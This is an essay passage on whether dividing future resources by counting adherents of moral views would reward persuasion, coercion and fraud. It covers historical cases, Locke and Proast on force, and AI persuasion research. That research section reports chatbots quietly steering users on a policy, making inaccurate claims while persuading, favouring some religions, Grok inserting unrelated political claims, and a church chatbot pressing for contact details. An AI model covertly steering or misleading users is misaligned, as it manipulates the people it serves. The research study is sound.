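Historians have proposed other causes of conversion, including the crushing of Coptic tax revolts in the ninth century, later persecution and the appeal of Islam itself. Saleh replies that the revolts happened mainly in the Nile Delta, while his tax records come from the Nile Valley, and that neither persecution nor religious appeal explains why the poor converted more. His case is weaker for the later period. The share of villages with a church or monastery fell from 16% in 1200 to 3% in 1500, even though from 1250 the tax was only about 1.4% of low and middle earners' wages. He accepts that persecution may explain part of that fall. The tax probably caused many conversions, especially in the first few centuries,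 but we can't tell from the evidence how many.

Tax registers also cannot show what the first converts believed. Some may have wanted only the tax exemption. But their children grew up as Muslims, and within a few generations their descendants could be as sincere as any other believers. Zuism in Iceland, which offered its members a tax refund, had no comparable way of producing sincere believers.

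The Egyptian treasury lost money whenever somebody converted to Islam, so rulers had to choose between gaining Muslims and keeping revenue. Around 750 they began to charge converts the higher land tax that only Copts had paid until then, but conversions continued. A headcount rule would not discourage seeking converts in this way, because each convert would bring resources to their new view, and its adherents could share those resources with the convert.

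### Hindu and Muslim preachers in British India

The census of British India recorded people's religion every ten years. From 1909, Muslims voted in separate electorates to choose Muslim members for reserved seats on the legislative councils. Hindu and Muslim politicians both used population figures when they argued over how many seats each community deserved.

In 1923 the Arya Samaj, a Hindu reform movement, launched a large campaign of *shuddhi*, or purification, to bring people of Hindu ancestry back to Hinduism. It concentrated on the Malkana Rajputs near Agra, who were nominally Muslim but kept many Hindu customs. Muslim organisations sent preachers to the same villages. Preaching to lax Muslims, or *tabligh*, grew into a movement of its own. Its best-known organisation, the Tablighi Jamaat, began in the 1920s among the Meos south of Delhi, who also mixed Hindu and Muslim customs.

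Historians have often partly blamed the census for this rivalry. It turned loosely defined communities into rivals with known sizes and growth rates, and before the First World War Hindu writers were already using its figures to warn that Hindus were dying out. Groups such as the Malkanas became valuable because they could plausibly be counted as either Hindu or Muslim. A ceremony could change their label without much change in how they lived, and the preachers on each side then tried to make their customs match it. If shares of the future depended on headcounts, people with mixed moral outlooks might attract similar attention.

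But counting was only one cause. The Arya Samaj had practised shuddhi since the nineteenth century, before separate electorates existed. The campaigns of the 1920s followed the collapse of a Hindu–Muslim alliance against British rule, and reports of forced conversions during a rebellion in Malabar in 1921 had alarmed many Hindus.

Politicians negotiated how many seats each community got, so converts did not directly bring more seats. A 1916 pact gave Muslims more seats than their population implied in provinces where they were a minority, and fewer in Punjab and Bengal, where they were the majority. Most villagers could not vote. At best, a convert slightly strengthened a community's case in the next round of bargaining. People still cared a great deal about the totals, which suggests that a race could begin before anyone has agreed on a headcount rule, if enough people expect numbers to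 matter.

### Advertising for signatures in Italy

Italy sets aside 0.8% of its income tax revenue and lets taxpayers choose who receives it. They can name the state, the Catholic Church or one of several smaller religious bodies. Many taxpayers make no choice, and the government divides their part in proportion to the choices of those who did. Each choice counts equally, however much tax the person paid.

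This rule gives churches a reason to pursue taxpayers who make no choice. Suppose that 40 out of 100 taxpayers make a choice, 32 of them for a large church and two for a small one. The large church receives 80% of the money and the small one 5%. If the small church persuades one more taxpayer to choose it, its share rises to 3/41, or 7.3%, and it gains the contributions of about 2.3 average taxpayers. The large church would gain only about half of one taxpayer's contribution from the same recruit, because large groups gain less than small ones when they recruit from outside the count.

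Churches compete for these signatures with advertisements, which often show their work for the poor. A taxpayer doesn't have to join the church or share its beliefs, and the Waldensians, a small Protestant church, get support from many people outside it. The competition costs money, but nobody has to fake a faith, and churches have some reason to spend the proceeds on things that outsiders value. A headcount rule that let people assign their share to any project, without declaring a moral outlook, might have similar effects, though it would still reward whoever advertised best.

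### A much larger prize, awarded once

The response to $80 in Iceland is weak evidence of how people would respond to thousands of stars. A larger prize would make far more persuasion and fraud worthwhile, and would tempt people who wouldn't fill in a form for a small refund. The Egyptian poll tax may be a better guide to how individuals react when the stakes are serious, though those conversions took place over centuries, under rulers who had other ways of putting pressure on people.

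Yearly payments can also be corrected. Norway recovered its money by reducing the diocese's grants over the following five years. If views receive their shares of the cosmos once and for all, there are no later payments to reduce, and a group that cheated may already control enough resources to resist any court. The Norwegian authorities learned of the problem only after the diocese had spent several years collecting money for members who hadn't consented, and the litigation took several more. Checks on a one-time count would have to end before anyone received a share.

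Each extra Catholic on the Oslo register cost the Norwegian taxpayer money but took nothing from the Baptists, who complained because their own members were on the list. Under a headcount rule with a fixed total, a false name reduces the share of every other view, so rivals would have more reason to help check the names. They would also have more reason to challenge genuine adherents of other views, so somebody impartial would still have to decide which names count.

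A nominal convert's value to a group depends on who controls the resources afterwards. The Norwegian grants went to the diocese, so a name on the register was enough to bring in money. If people instead received their galaxies personally, someone who had been paid to sign up to a view could use the galaxies for something else. Groups would then have to win sincere converts or bind people before the count to hand over their shares.

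## How far can AI systems change people's views?

Winning sincere converts has always taken people a lot of time. The Hindu and Muslim campaigns of the 1920s had to send preachers to talk with people in one village after another. AI systems can now hold such conversations, and they persuade people better than human experts do on policies and charities. But most of the effect fades within months, and few researchers have tested whether AI can change a moral or religious outlook.

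### AI systems against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

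The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each over their careers. The table gives the average change in participants' ratings, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Change in points |
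|---|---|
| AI systems | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Best of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |

The coaching had 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. This helped them slightly at most. Limiting the AI made much more difference. The debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more, so the AI's advantage seems to come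 mainly from how much information it can supply.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

These effects shrank over time. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. But if shares depended on a headcount on a known date, campaigners could hold their conversations in the last few days before it, and most of the effect would remain when people were counted.

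A headcount would record how many people changed sides, which an average change in points doesn't show. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of making AI more persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a chatbot. Of eight strategies, telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Framing arguments to suit the listener's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction.

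Training also mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues built a separate model that predicted which of a dozen possible replies would change the listener's mind most. With its help, a small model that anyone can download moved opinion by about 9 points, up from about 6. That matched one version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points.

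The most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones.

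In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. Given these results, truth would have almost no advantage within a single conversation in Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, even if it does better once people have time to check.

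### Eight weeks of quiet argument

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues its case during ordinary use. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used an unmodified version, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

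The eight weeks of quiet argument changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, but a more sensitive measure that combined three questions detected an effect about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The assistant rarely had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics. A typical mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings saw over twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views did not change more.

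The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, while many of the assistant's remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for a remark within a day of that survey, the effect was about three times the average, but still less than a third of the open conversation's.

Some users noticed, and they rated the modified assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, which would make it easier to catch. But supporters of a moral view don't need to hide what they are doing, just as missionaries usually don't. They would mainly need people to agree to a conversation.

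### From opinions to moral outlooks

Changing one's mind about basic income is a much smaller step than adopting a new moral outlook. Two people with the same values can disagree about a policy because they expect different results from it, so new facts may be enough to change a policy opinion. A moral outlook affects many judgements, and family, friends and community often reinforce it.

Lasting changes in moral judgement seem possible. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave 124 people 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a chatbot before answering it again. One group's chatbot reasoned from fixed moral rules and the other's from utilitarianism. Each group moved towards its chatbot's view, and the two groups ended up almost a full standard deviation apart. Two weeks later, when participants answered without a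 chatbot, the gap was still between a half and three quarters of a standard deviation. But they were answering the same 20 dilemmas, so some may have remembered what they or the chatbot had said.

A second experiment, with 274 people, also measured support for 11 proposed laws. Talking to the rule-based chatbot made people lean more towards rules, and this shift was associated with less support for almost all the laws. The utilitarian chatbot changed how people answered the dilemmas but had no comparable effect on their views of the laws. People can evidently learn to answer dilemmas as a utilitarian would without applying the theory elsewhere, let alone adopting utilitarian goals for the far future.

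Dilemmas may also make people unusually easy to influence. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that people followed a chatbot's moral advice even when it gave no reasons, perhaps because they welcomed any way out of a hard choice. Following the advice is weak evidence that anyone adopted the outlook behind it.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Short chats made lenient ratings stricter by more than a point and strict ratings more lenient by about half a point, and the changes remained two weeks later. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate the same acts again. Teng and colleagues report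 that further checks ruled out this drift as the cause, but the study is small.

People can also find an AI convincing without it changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants thought AI advisers more convincing and trustworthy than human ones. Yet participants made much the same donation decisions whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody.

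There is even less evidence about religion. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion or worldview and felt drawn to another, testing every pairing of 14 religions and worldviews. The models tended to encourage people to become Catholics, Bahá'ís or Sikhs and to discourage them from leaving those faiths. They tended to discourage people from becoming atheists, agnostics or Jehovah's Witnesses and to encourage them to leave those groups. No model openly urged anyone to convert, and the study measured only the replies, so it can't show whether they would affect a real person's faith. Zheng et al. (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, cite earlier research suggesting that robot preachers weaken religious commitment.

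Churches are already trying AI chatbots. A writer for Asia Times (2026) asked "Apostle Stephen", a chatbot run by the Redeemed Christian Church of God, about the church's congregations in Coventry. The chatbot requested a name, email address and phone number, and insisted when the writer declined. Even if AI proves bad at changing anyone's faith, it could find interested people and pass their details to human missionaries.

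### What AI changes in a race

AI makes each conversation cheaper. At the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, a canvasser earns about £33 in 14 minutes, while an AI can write its side of the conversation for pennies. But campaigners still have to find people willing to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

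Those figures are for elections, but a campaign for a share of the cosmos could justify paying people to listen. Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes. Paying each of the world's eight billion people for one conversation at that rate would cost about £22 billion, which a rich government or company could afford. This is only a rough guide to what a campaign could attempt, because many people would refuse and rivals would pay for conversations of their own.

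The number of people an AI system can talk to may therefore matter more than how persuasive it is. Going by the 2026 results, replacing professional canvassers with AI would roughly double the effect of each conversation. But the 19 canvassers held only 975 conversations in their policy experiment, while an AI system with enough computing power could hold millions at once. Even an AI no more persuasive than a good debater could argue with almost everyone who has a phone. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are.

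The eight-week experiment gives good reason to doubt that scale is enough to change people's views, since even an assistant in daily use had few chances to argue. The question of how to use distant galaxies would presumably come up even less often than basic income. Still, a headcount rule would reward small effects that often wouldn't change an election's result. A campaign that won over 1% of the world's people would gain 1% of all the resources for its view.

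Personal tailoring has mattered less than many people feared, though the evidence is mixed. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving chatbots information about the listener's opinions, age, politics and other characteristics added less than half a point, on average, to their persuasive effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a study in which messages written to fit a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones.

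AI could also give power to whoever runs the models. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, as Velez and colleagues recount. A company could have more influence by deciding which views its models will argue for. In the contest model, an AI that helps only one side changes how much the sides spend and how many people each wins, while one that makes both sides' spending more effective to the same degree changes neither. Small models that anyone can download limit this power, since a group that a company refuses to serve can train its own model to persuade people.

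### Two early warnings

Researchers worried about such a race before most people had used a chatbot. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *Persuasion Tools* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Kokotajlo expected both persuasion and defences against it to improve gradually. But access to the best tools would be unequal, and large ideologies would have more money and data to build them. Kokotajlo thought the likely result was a world with fewer, more powerful ideologies that were better at spreading and harder to leave.

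Beth Barnes, an AI researcher, argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that campaigns have little effect because they get little personal time with anyone. AI companions, tutors, therapists and assistants could have plenty, and might influence people as much as an opinionated and charismatic spouse. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such a companion would be possible at least a year before AI could make long-term plans, and the same chance for an assistant that people trusted to filter their news. Barnes gave a 15% chance to a stronger form of persuasion, in which half of the people who talked to an AI would come to trust it above all other sources, even after a warning that it might lie.

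Barnes also argued that ideologies already compete, and that those spread most aggressively tend to grow. Persuasive AI would strengthen this tendency by passing beliefs on more reliably and making it matter less whether they are true. A headcount rule would strengthen it further, because growing ideologies would also receive more resources.

Later experiments support some of these expectations. Larger models have become more persuasive only gradually, as Kokotajlo predicted, and Velez's assistant had trouble getting people to spend time on the subject it was trying to discuss, the problem that Barnes identified. At least on policy questions, however, plain information has worked better than the methods either of them described. Barnes guessed that AI would persuade mainly through standard tactics, rhetorical flourishes and faked sympathy, and Kokotajlo imagined tools that would learn which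 conversational tricks work on each type of person. The cheap model that matched GPT-4o also suggests that access to good persuaders may be less unequal than Kokotajlo feared.

Nobody has properly tested whether a long relationship with an AI system makes it more persuasive. Participants in the eight-week experiment had used their assistant for only a month when it began to argue, and they knew they were in a study. Its arguments had a larger effect on those who trusted it more, but the difference could be due to chance. Someone who has confided in an AI companion for years might be much easier to influence.

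### AI advisers as a defence

People could also use AI to resist persuasion. Barnes suggested systems that help people filter what they read by separating manipulative content from useful information. Fact-checking would help where the experiments found listeners weakest. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated checker whose ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. An AI adviser might also reduce a long stream of claims to a few points and let its user consider them slowly. Persuasive AI lost its advantage when it had to write briefly and slowly, so such an adviser could remove much of that advantage, though this is a guess.

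Fact-checking can't settle moral questions. An adviser could point out a bad argument or present the best case for the other side, but it would have to decide which arguments deserve attention, and that decision can favour one view.

The main objection is that an adviser people trust is well placed to steer them. In Barnes's assistant scenario, people rely on an AI because it is right about everyday matters they can check, then trust it on questions they can't and let it choose much of what they read. Its makers may not intend to influence anyone. The models that Israelsen and colleagues tested favoured some religions over others without being told to. Barnes also warned that even a careful attempt to build truthful systems could lock in existing biases.

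In a conversion race, some makers would deliberately build AI advisers that entrench their users' views. Keeping an adherent is worth as much as winning one, so supporters of a view would have a reason to offer fellow adherents an adviser that judges rival arguments more harshly than their own. Barnes expected people to accept such protection, for themselves and their children, out of fear that some other AI would manipulate them. If everyone accepted it, there would be fewer conversions and less reason to campaign, but people would also rarely hear a good argument against what they already believed.

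Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could put the same questions to it repeatedly and look for changes. Such audits should work better for an adviser that gives everyone similar answers than for one that adapts to years of private conversations. Their finding that quiet steering had little effect is only partly reassuring, because their assistant could steer people only when the relevant subject came up, whereas people would consult a moral adviser just when someone was trying to change their mind.

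## Does counting adherents reward coercion?

Besides persuading people, a group can change a headcount by threatening people until they join it, or by killing, expelling or disqualifying those who hold other views.

### What force is worth

Under the headcount rule, a forced convert counts as much as a willing one. A side can also increase its share by removing a rival's adherents. If two views have 50 adherents each and one side kills or expels ten of the other's, its own share rises from 50% to 55.6% (50 of 90). Forcing the same ten people to convert would have raised it to 60%.

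Large groups gain more from removing rivals than small groups do. If N people share resources R in proportion to numbers, a group of n gains nR/(N(N − 1)) by removing one rival. That is n/(N − 1) times what it would gain by converting one. In a population of 100, a group of 90 gains 91% as much from a removal as from a conversion, while a group of ten gains only 10% as much. A large majority therefore has the strongest reason to remove rivals, and it is usually the group most able to do so.

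When there are more than two views, some of the gain goes to bystanders. In the earlier example of 100 people and 1,000 galaxies, suppose the fifty settlers kill one of the twenty conservationists. The settlers gain about 5 galaxies, and the thirty utilitarians gain about 3 without doing anything.

Suppose the settlers instead order the conservationists to convert or leave, and half convert and half leave. The settlers then make up 60 of the remaining 90 people, and their share rises from 500 galaxies to 667. Every conservationist who converts or leaves increases the settlers' share.

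Expelling rivals raises a group's share only if the exiles drop out of the count, and a worldwide count would include them wherever they went. Killing would have to be on a monstrous scale to make much difference. If two views had four billion adherents each, killing 400 million people would raise the killers' share from 50% to 52.6%. It would be far easier to strike rivals off the register by refusing them papers or accusing them of lying about their views. A count taken before the violence would remove the gain from all these methods, which helps explain why Bosnia kept using its pre-war census to allocate public posts after the war of the 1990s.

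### Locke and Proast on force and belief

The English philosopher John Locke thought that force could never produce a sincere believer. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), he gave three reasons why governments should not use force to spread a religion. First, they have no authority to do so. God has not given it to them, and people can't, because no one can believe something merely because a ruler orders it. Second, prison and torture can change what people say and do, but only "Light and Evidence" can change their opinions, and worship without belief adds hypocrisy to a person's other sins. Third, even if force did change minds, it would not lead more people to the truth. Rulers disagree about religion and at most one religion is true, so most rulers would be forcing their subjects into error.

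In *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), the Oxford clergyman Jonas Proast attacked the claim that force is useless. He agreed that force cannot replace reasons, but thought it could help "indirectly and at a distance" by making people consider reasons they would otherwise ignore. He argued that most people take their religion from their upbringing, from people they admire or from self-interest, and then study only their own side's arguments. When they refuse every polite request to think again, he thought, a penalty may at least make them ask whether their religion is worth the trouble.

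Proast wanted the penalties to be moderate, though he didn't say exactly how moderate. He agreed with Locke that burning people or leaving them to rot in prison discourages conversion. The victims come to hate the religion responsible, and spectators start to suspect that anyone willing to suffer so much for a belief has good grounds for it.

Augustine had defended force in a similar way more than a thousand years earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, he cited many people whom force and teaching together had brought back to the Catholic Church, and who now believed sincerely. Their gratitude is weak evidence of sincere belief, since people punished for dissent have good reason to tell a bishop they are grateful for the punishment.

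Locke replied in *A third letter for toleration* (1692) that Proast's penalties would stop as soon as someone conformed, and that there is "nothing easier, than to profess in Words". Proast wanted the penalties to make people think, but a dissenter could escape a fine by attending the official church without thinking about what it taught.

### Waldron's assessment

In *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron asked whether Locke's argument could dissuade a persecutor today and found it "inadequate and unconvincing". Like Proast, he thought that force could change beliefs indirectly. *Between Subject and Magistrate* explains that, in Waldron's view, a ruler can find out which books people read and which arguments they listen to, and use force against those sources.

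Waldron also pointed out that Locke's argument works only against people who persecute in order to produce belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*, Waldron gave the example of a government that persecutes a religion to keep the peace. A group in a conversion race could also have a worldly aim, such as gaining more galaxies. It would then need people who count as adherents, but it might not care what they believe.

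Some of Locke's defenders reply that force produces the wrong kind of belief. Mendus (2008), in *Religion and Toleration*, grants that coercion can change minds, as it changes Winston Smith's at the end of Orwell's *1984*. But she suggests that God wants people to believe freely, so a persecutor who cares about their salvation still fails. Bou-Habib (2003), in *Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution*, likewise argues that Locke's main concern was sincerity. These replies may rescue Locke's case against religious persecution, but they would deter a group seeking galaxies only if the count excluded people who had not formed their beliefs freely.

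A different defence would apply to more persecutors. *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* (2015) argues that Locke's real point was that persecution makes its victims distrustful and hostile, and so less likely to convert. Proast agreed that severe cruelty has this effect, so he and Locke disagreed mainly about milder pressure.

### Counting what people declare

If a headcount records only declarations, Locke's argument that force cannot change beliefs gives people almost no protection from coercion. He may be right, but a false declaration made out of fear still counts as much as a sincere one. The victim's hostility doesn't change the count either, unless it leads to open refusal or revolt.

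A secret ballot would help by hiding each person's answer from anyone who might punish them for it. But if officials published results for each village, an armed group could threaten to punish any village whose total it disliked. Secrecy would also be hard to keep if people later received their own galaxies and used them in ways that revealed their views.

Personal ownership would weaken threats, just as it weakens bribes, because people could use their galaxies as they liked once the danger had passed. Coercers therefore gain most from threats when the resources go straight to an organisation that acts for their view.

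### Forced baptism in Spain and Portugal

Threats can quickly change what people profess, but their beliefs may follow slowly and unevenly, as happened when Jews in Spain and Portugal were forced to convert. In June 1391 a mob attacked the Jewish quarter of Seville, and the violence spread to cities across Castile and Aragon. Rioters killed many Jews and made others choose between baptism and death. Tens of thousands probably accepted baptism then and in the next few decades, though estimates vary widely.

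The Church now regarded the converts, or conversos, as Christians, and their children grew up as Christians. Some conversos went on practising Judaism in secret, often with help from neighbours and relatives who were still Jews. From the 1480s the Spanish Inquisition, a Church court under royal control, tried many of them. It could punish a converso for lighting Sabbath candles, which an unbaptised Jew could do legally.

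In 1492 King Ferdinand and Queen Isabella gave Spain's remaining Jews four months to leave, though those who accepted baptism could stay. The official reason was that Jews were drawing conversos back to their old religion. The expulsion thus had the kind of purpose Waldron described, since it cut conversos off from people who could teach them Judaism. Estimates of the number who left range from about 40,000 to well over 100,000.

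Many of the exiles went to Portugal, where King Manuel I ordered all Jews to leave in December 1496. He then changed course, apparently because he didn't want to lose them. In 1497 his officials took Jewish children from their parents and baptised them, then prevented most of the adults from leaving and baptised them by force too. Manuel promised that nobody would investigate the converts' beliefs for twenty years. The promise suggests that he knew they had converted only in name and expected them to come to believe over time.

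Over generations, coerced conversion had mixed results. Teresa of Ávila, one of the most celebrated Catholic saints, was the granddaughter of a converso whom the Inquisition had punished for practising Judaism. Yet in the Portuguese town of Belmonte, some families still kept Jewish customs in secret in the twentieth century. Ferg and Hall (2022), in *Orthodoxy, Orthopraxy, and Locke's Arguments for Toleration*, note that if rulers ban a practice for long enough, a community in hiding can stop seeing it as a duty. Or the community may keep the practice but give it a new meaning. Scholars disagree about whether some customs of such communities are still Jewish.

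Historians also disagree about how many conversos were secret Jews in the 1480s. Much of the evidence comes from the Inquisition, which confiscated the property of people it convicted and could torture those who denied the charge. Its judges had to infer belief from conduct, such as whether someone avoided pork, and a frightened person could eat pork in front of neighbours to avoid suspicion.

None of these rulers was trying to win a share of resources by headcount, and they had political and financial motives as well as religious ones, so we can't infer from these events how often a headcount rule would lead to violence. But the events are evidence against the strongest form of Locke's claim. Force did not convince the people baptized in 1391 or 1497, but it determined who taught their children, and many of their descendants became sincere Catholics.

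### When only sincere belief counts

Nobody can yet measure sincere moral belief reliably. If someone could, and only sincere belief counted, a threat made the day before the count would be useless, as Locke would expect. A group that wanted to use force would have to use it as Proast and Waldron described, to control what people learn, whom they meet and what they can read. It might take over schools, close borders, ban rival teachers or separate children from their parents.

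*Between Subject and Magistrate* objects that Waldron assumes too much about what rulers know. To suppress a belief at its source, they must know from outward signs who holds it and which books or meetings encourage it. The Inquisition often had to guess. A reliable test of sincere belief would make false declarations worthless, but it would also supply this knowledge. A group could indoctrinate more efficiently by testing the people under its control well before the count, so that it could find out which methods had worked and keep indoctrinating the people who still held out.

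This slower coercion may do more lasting harm. People who sign a false declaration keep their own beliefs and, if they survive, can return to them openly once the danger has passed. People who grow up hearing only one view may never want another, and they are unlikely to complain that they were wronged. If that view then receives a permanent share of the future based on its number of adherents, there may be nobody left who wants to reopen the question.

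However, slow coercion takes years, needs teachers as well as soldiers, and may produce the hostility that Locke predicted. If the count took place a few months after it was announced, governments would have little time for slow coercion, so measuring sincere belief would probably prevent far more coercion than it caused. But with thirty years' notice, a government could raise a whole generation to hold the belief it wanted counted.

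It would also be hard to say which kinds of teaching are coercive. Proast listed parents and tutors among the people who may use moderate force for religious ends. International human-rights law forbids coercion in matters of belief, but parents everywhere teach their children what to value, and most limit what their children read and whom they meet. A rule strict enough to cover every government that indoctrinates children might also cover many ordinary families.

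### Cancelling forced conversions

Perhaps a court could refuse to count conversions made under threat. That would reduce the reward for coercion, but would eliminate it only if the court found every case. A group that forces 100 people to convert and has 60 of the conversions cancelled still gains 40 adherents. To eliminate the reward without finding every case, the court would have to add a penalty. If the group also lost one adherent's share for each case found, coercion would bring no net gain once the court found half of the cases. If it lost three shares for each, finding a quarter would be enough.

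Penalties give rivals a reason to make false accusations. A rival could send its own adherents to join a group and then claim that the group had threatened them. The group's other adherents would bear the loss, so the court would be punishing people who had threatened nobody.

The court also has to decide how to count the people whose conversions it cancels. Suppose that two views have 50 adherents each, one side forces ten of the other's to convert, and the court removes all ten from the count. The guilty side then has 50 of 90, or 55.6%, the same share as if it had killed them. To remove the gain, the court has to count the ten under their former view. But some of them may now sincerely prefer the new one, and the court would be assigning them to a view they now reject.

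The judges would need to be independent of every view with something to gain. Locke imagined two rival churches in Constantinople, each sure that it was right and so entitled to punish the other. He wrote that "Every Church is Orthodox to it self" and that no judge on earth could settle which one was right. A court for forced conversions would have an easier task, because it could decide whether someone had made a threat without deciding whose view was correct. Locke wanted governments to protect people's lives, liberty and property whatever their religion.

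The medieval Church shows what can happen when the institution that decides whether a conversion is valid also gains from it. The Church forbade forced baptism in principle, but in 1201 Pope Innocent III ruled that people who accepted baptism to escape violence or loss had still consented in a sense and had to remain Christians. Only those who had objected throughout were exempt. Even that exemption did little for the Jews of Portugal. Bishop Fernando Coutinho said he had seen people dragged to the font by their hair and argued that they had never become Christians, but the authorities treated the baptisms as valid.

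An impartial court would still face hard cases. Medieval Egypt's poll tax, for example, put heavy pressure on poor Copts to convert but very little on rich ones. If the court counts such a tax as coercion, it might have to void the conversions of a whole social class, but if it doesn't, groups can use taxes instead of threats.

### The children of converts

The children of forced converts are the hardest case, because they may sincerely hold a view that their families would never have adopted freely. Locke wrote that "No body is born a Member of any Church", since otherwise people would inherit their religion as they inherit land. By that reasoning, a headcount should go by what the children believe once they are old enough to judge. But under that rule, a group that uses force early enough keeps its gains, as the Christian rulers of Spain and Portugal did.

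The court could count the children under their grandparents' view instead. This would deny the group its reward, but it would give part of the future to a view in the name of people who reject it. It would also be hard to know where to stop, since many people have ancestors who converted under pressure. And a rule based on ancestry can easily harm the victims, as it did in Spain, where many institutions excluded conversos' descendants even if they were sincere Christians.

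Leaving the children out would deny them any say because of a wrong done to their parents. It would also raise the share of every other view, including any whose adherents had encouraged the violence without taking part.

It seems better to count the children by their own adult views and address the coercion separately by reducing the guilty group's share and compensating the group that lost adherents. In the example with 50 adherents on each side, suppose the ten forced converts have died, leaving ten children who sincerely hold the new view. The count would be 60 to 40, and the court could transfer ten adherents' shares back without reclassifying anyone. This remedy is practical only while people can establish who used force against whom. After several generations, the group that lost adherents may no longer exist, and most of the people who would lose shares in the transfer might be descendants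 of the people who were coerced.

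## Should rival views stop competing for adherents, and could they agree to?

Even if a court cancelled every forced conversion, each view would still have a reason to campaign, because a convert won by fair means brings in as many galaxies as a forced one. In 2013, two writers close to the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good, disagreed about whether such campaigns are worth the effort. One used the headcount rule in his calculation, though neither was discussing a plan to count adherents.

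### Tomasik's case for spreading values

Tomasik's essay *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, published on his website Reducing Suffering, compares two ways of spending money on the long-term future. One is to make humanity more likely to survive and settle space, and the other is to win supporters for a particular view. His example is Bob, a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people find this aim pointless or even repellent.

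Suppose people settle space with probability P, and U of the N people who shape the future share Bob's view. If resources follow numbers, Bob can expect a fraction P × U/N of what he wants. Raising either P or U by 1% raises that fraction by 1%, so Bob should work on whichever he can raise by the larger percentage. Tomasik guessed that an organisation with millions of dollars would be lucky to raise P by 0.1%, but could plausibly win 1%, 5% or 10% more supporters for a rare view.

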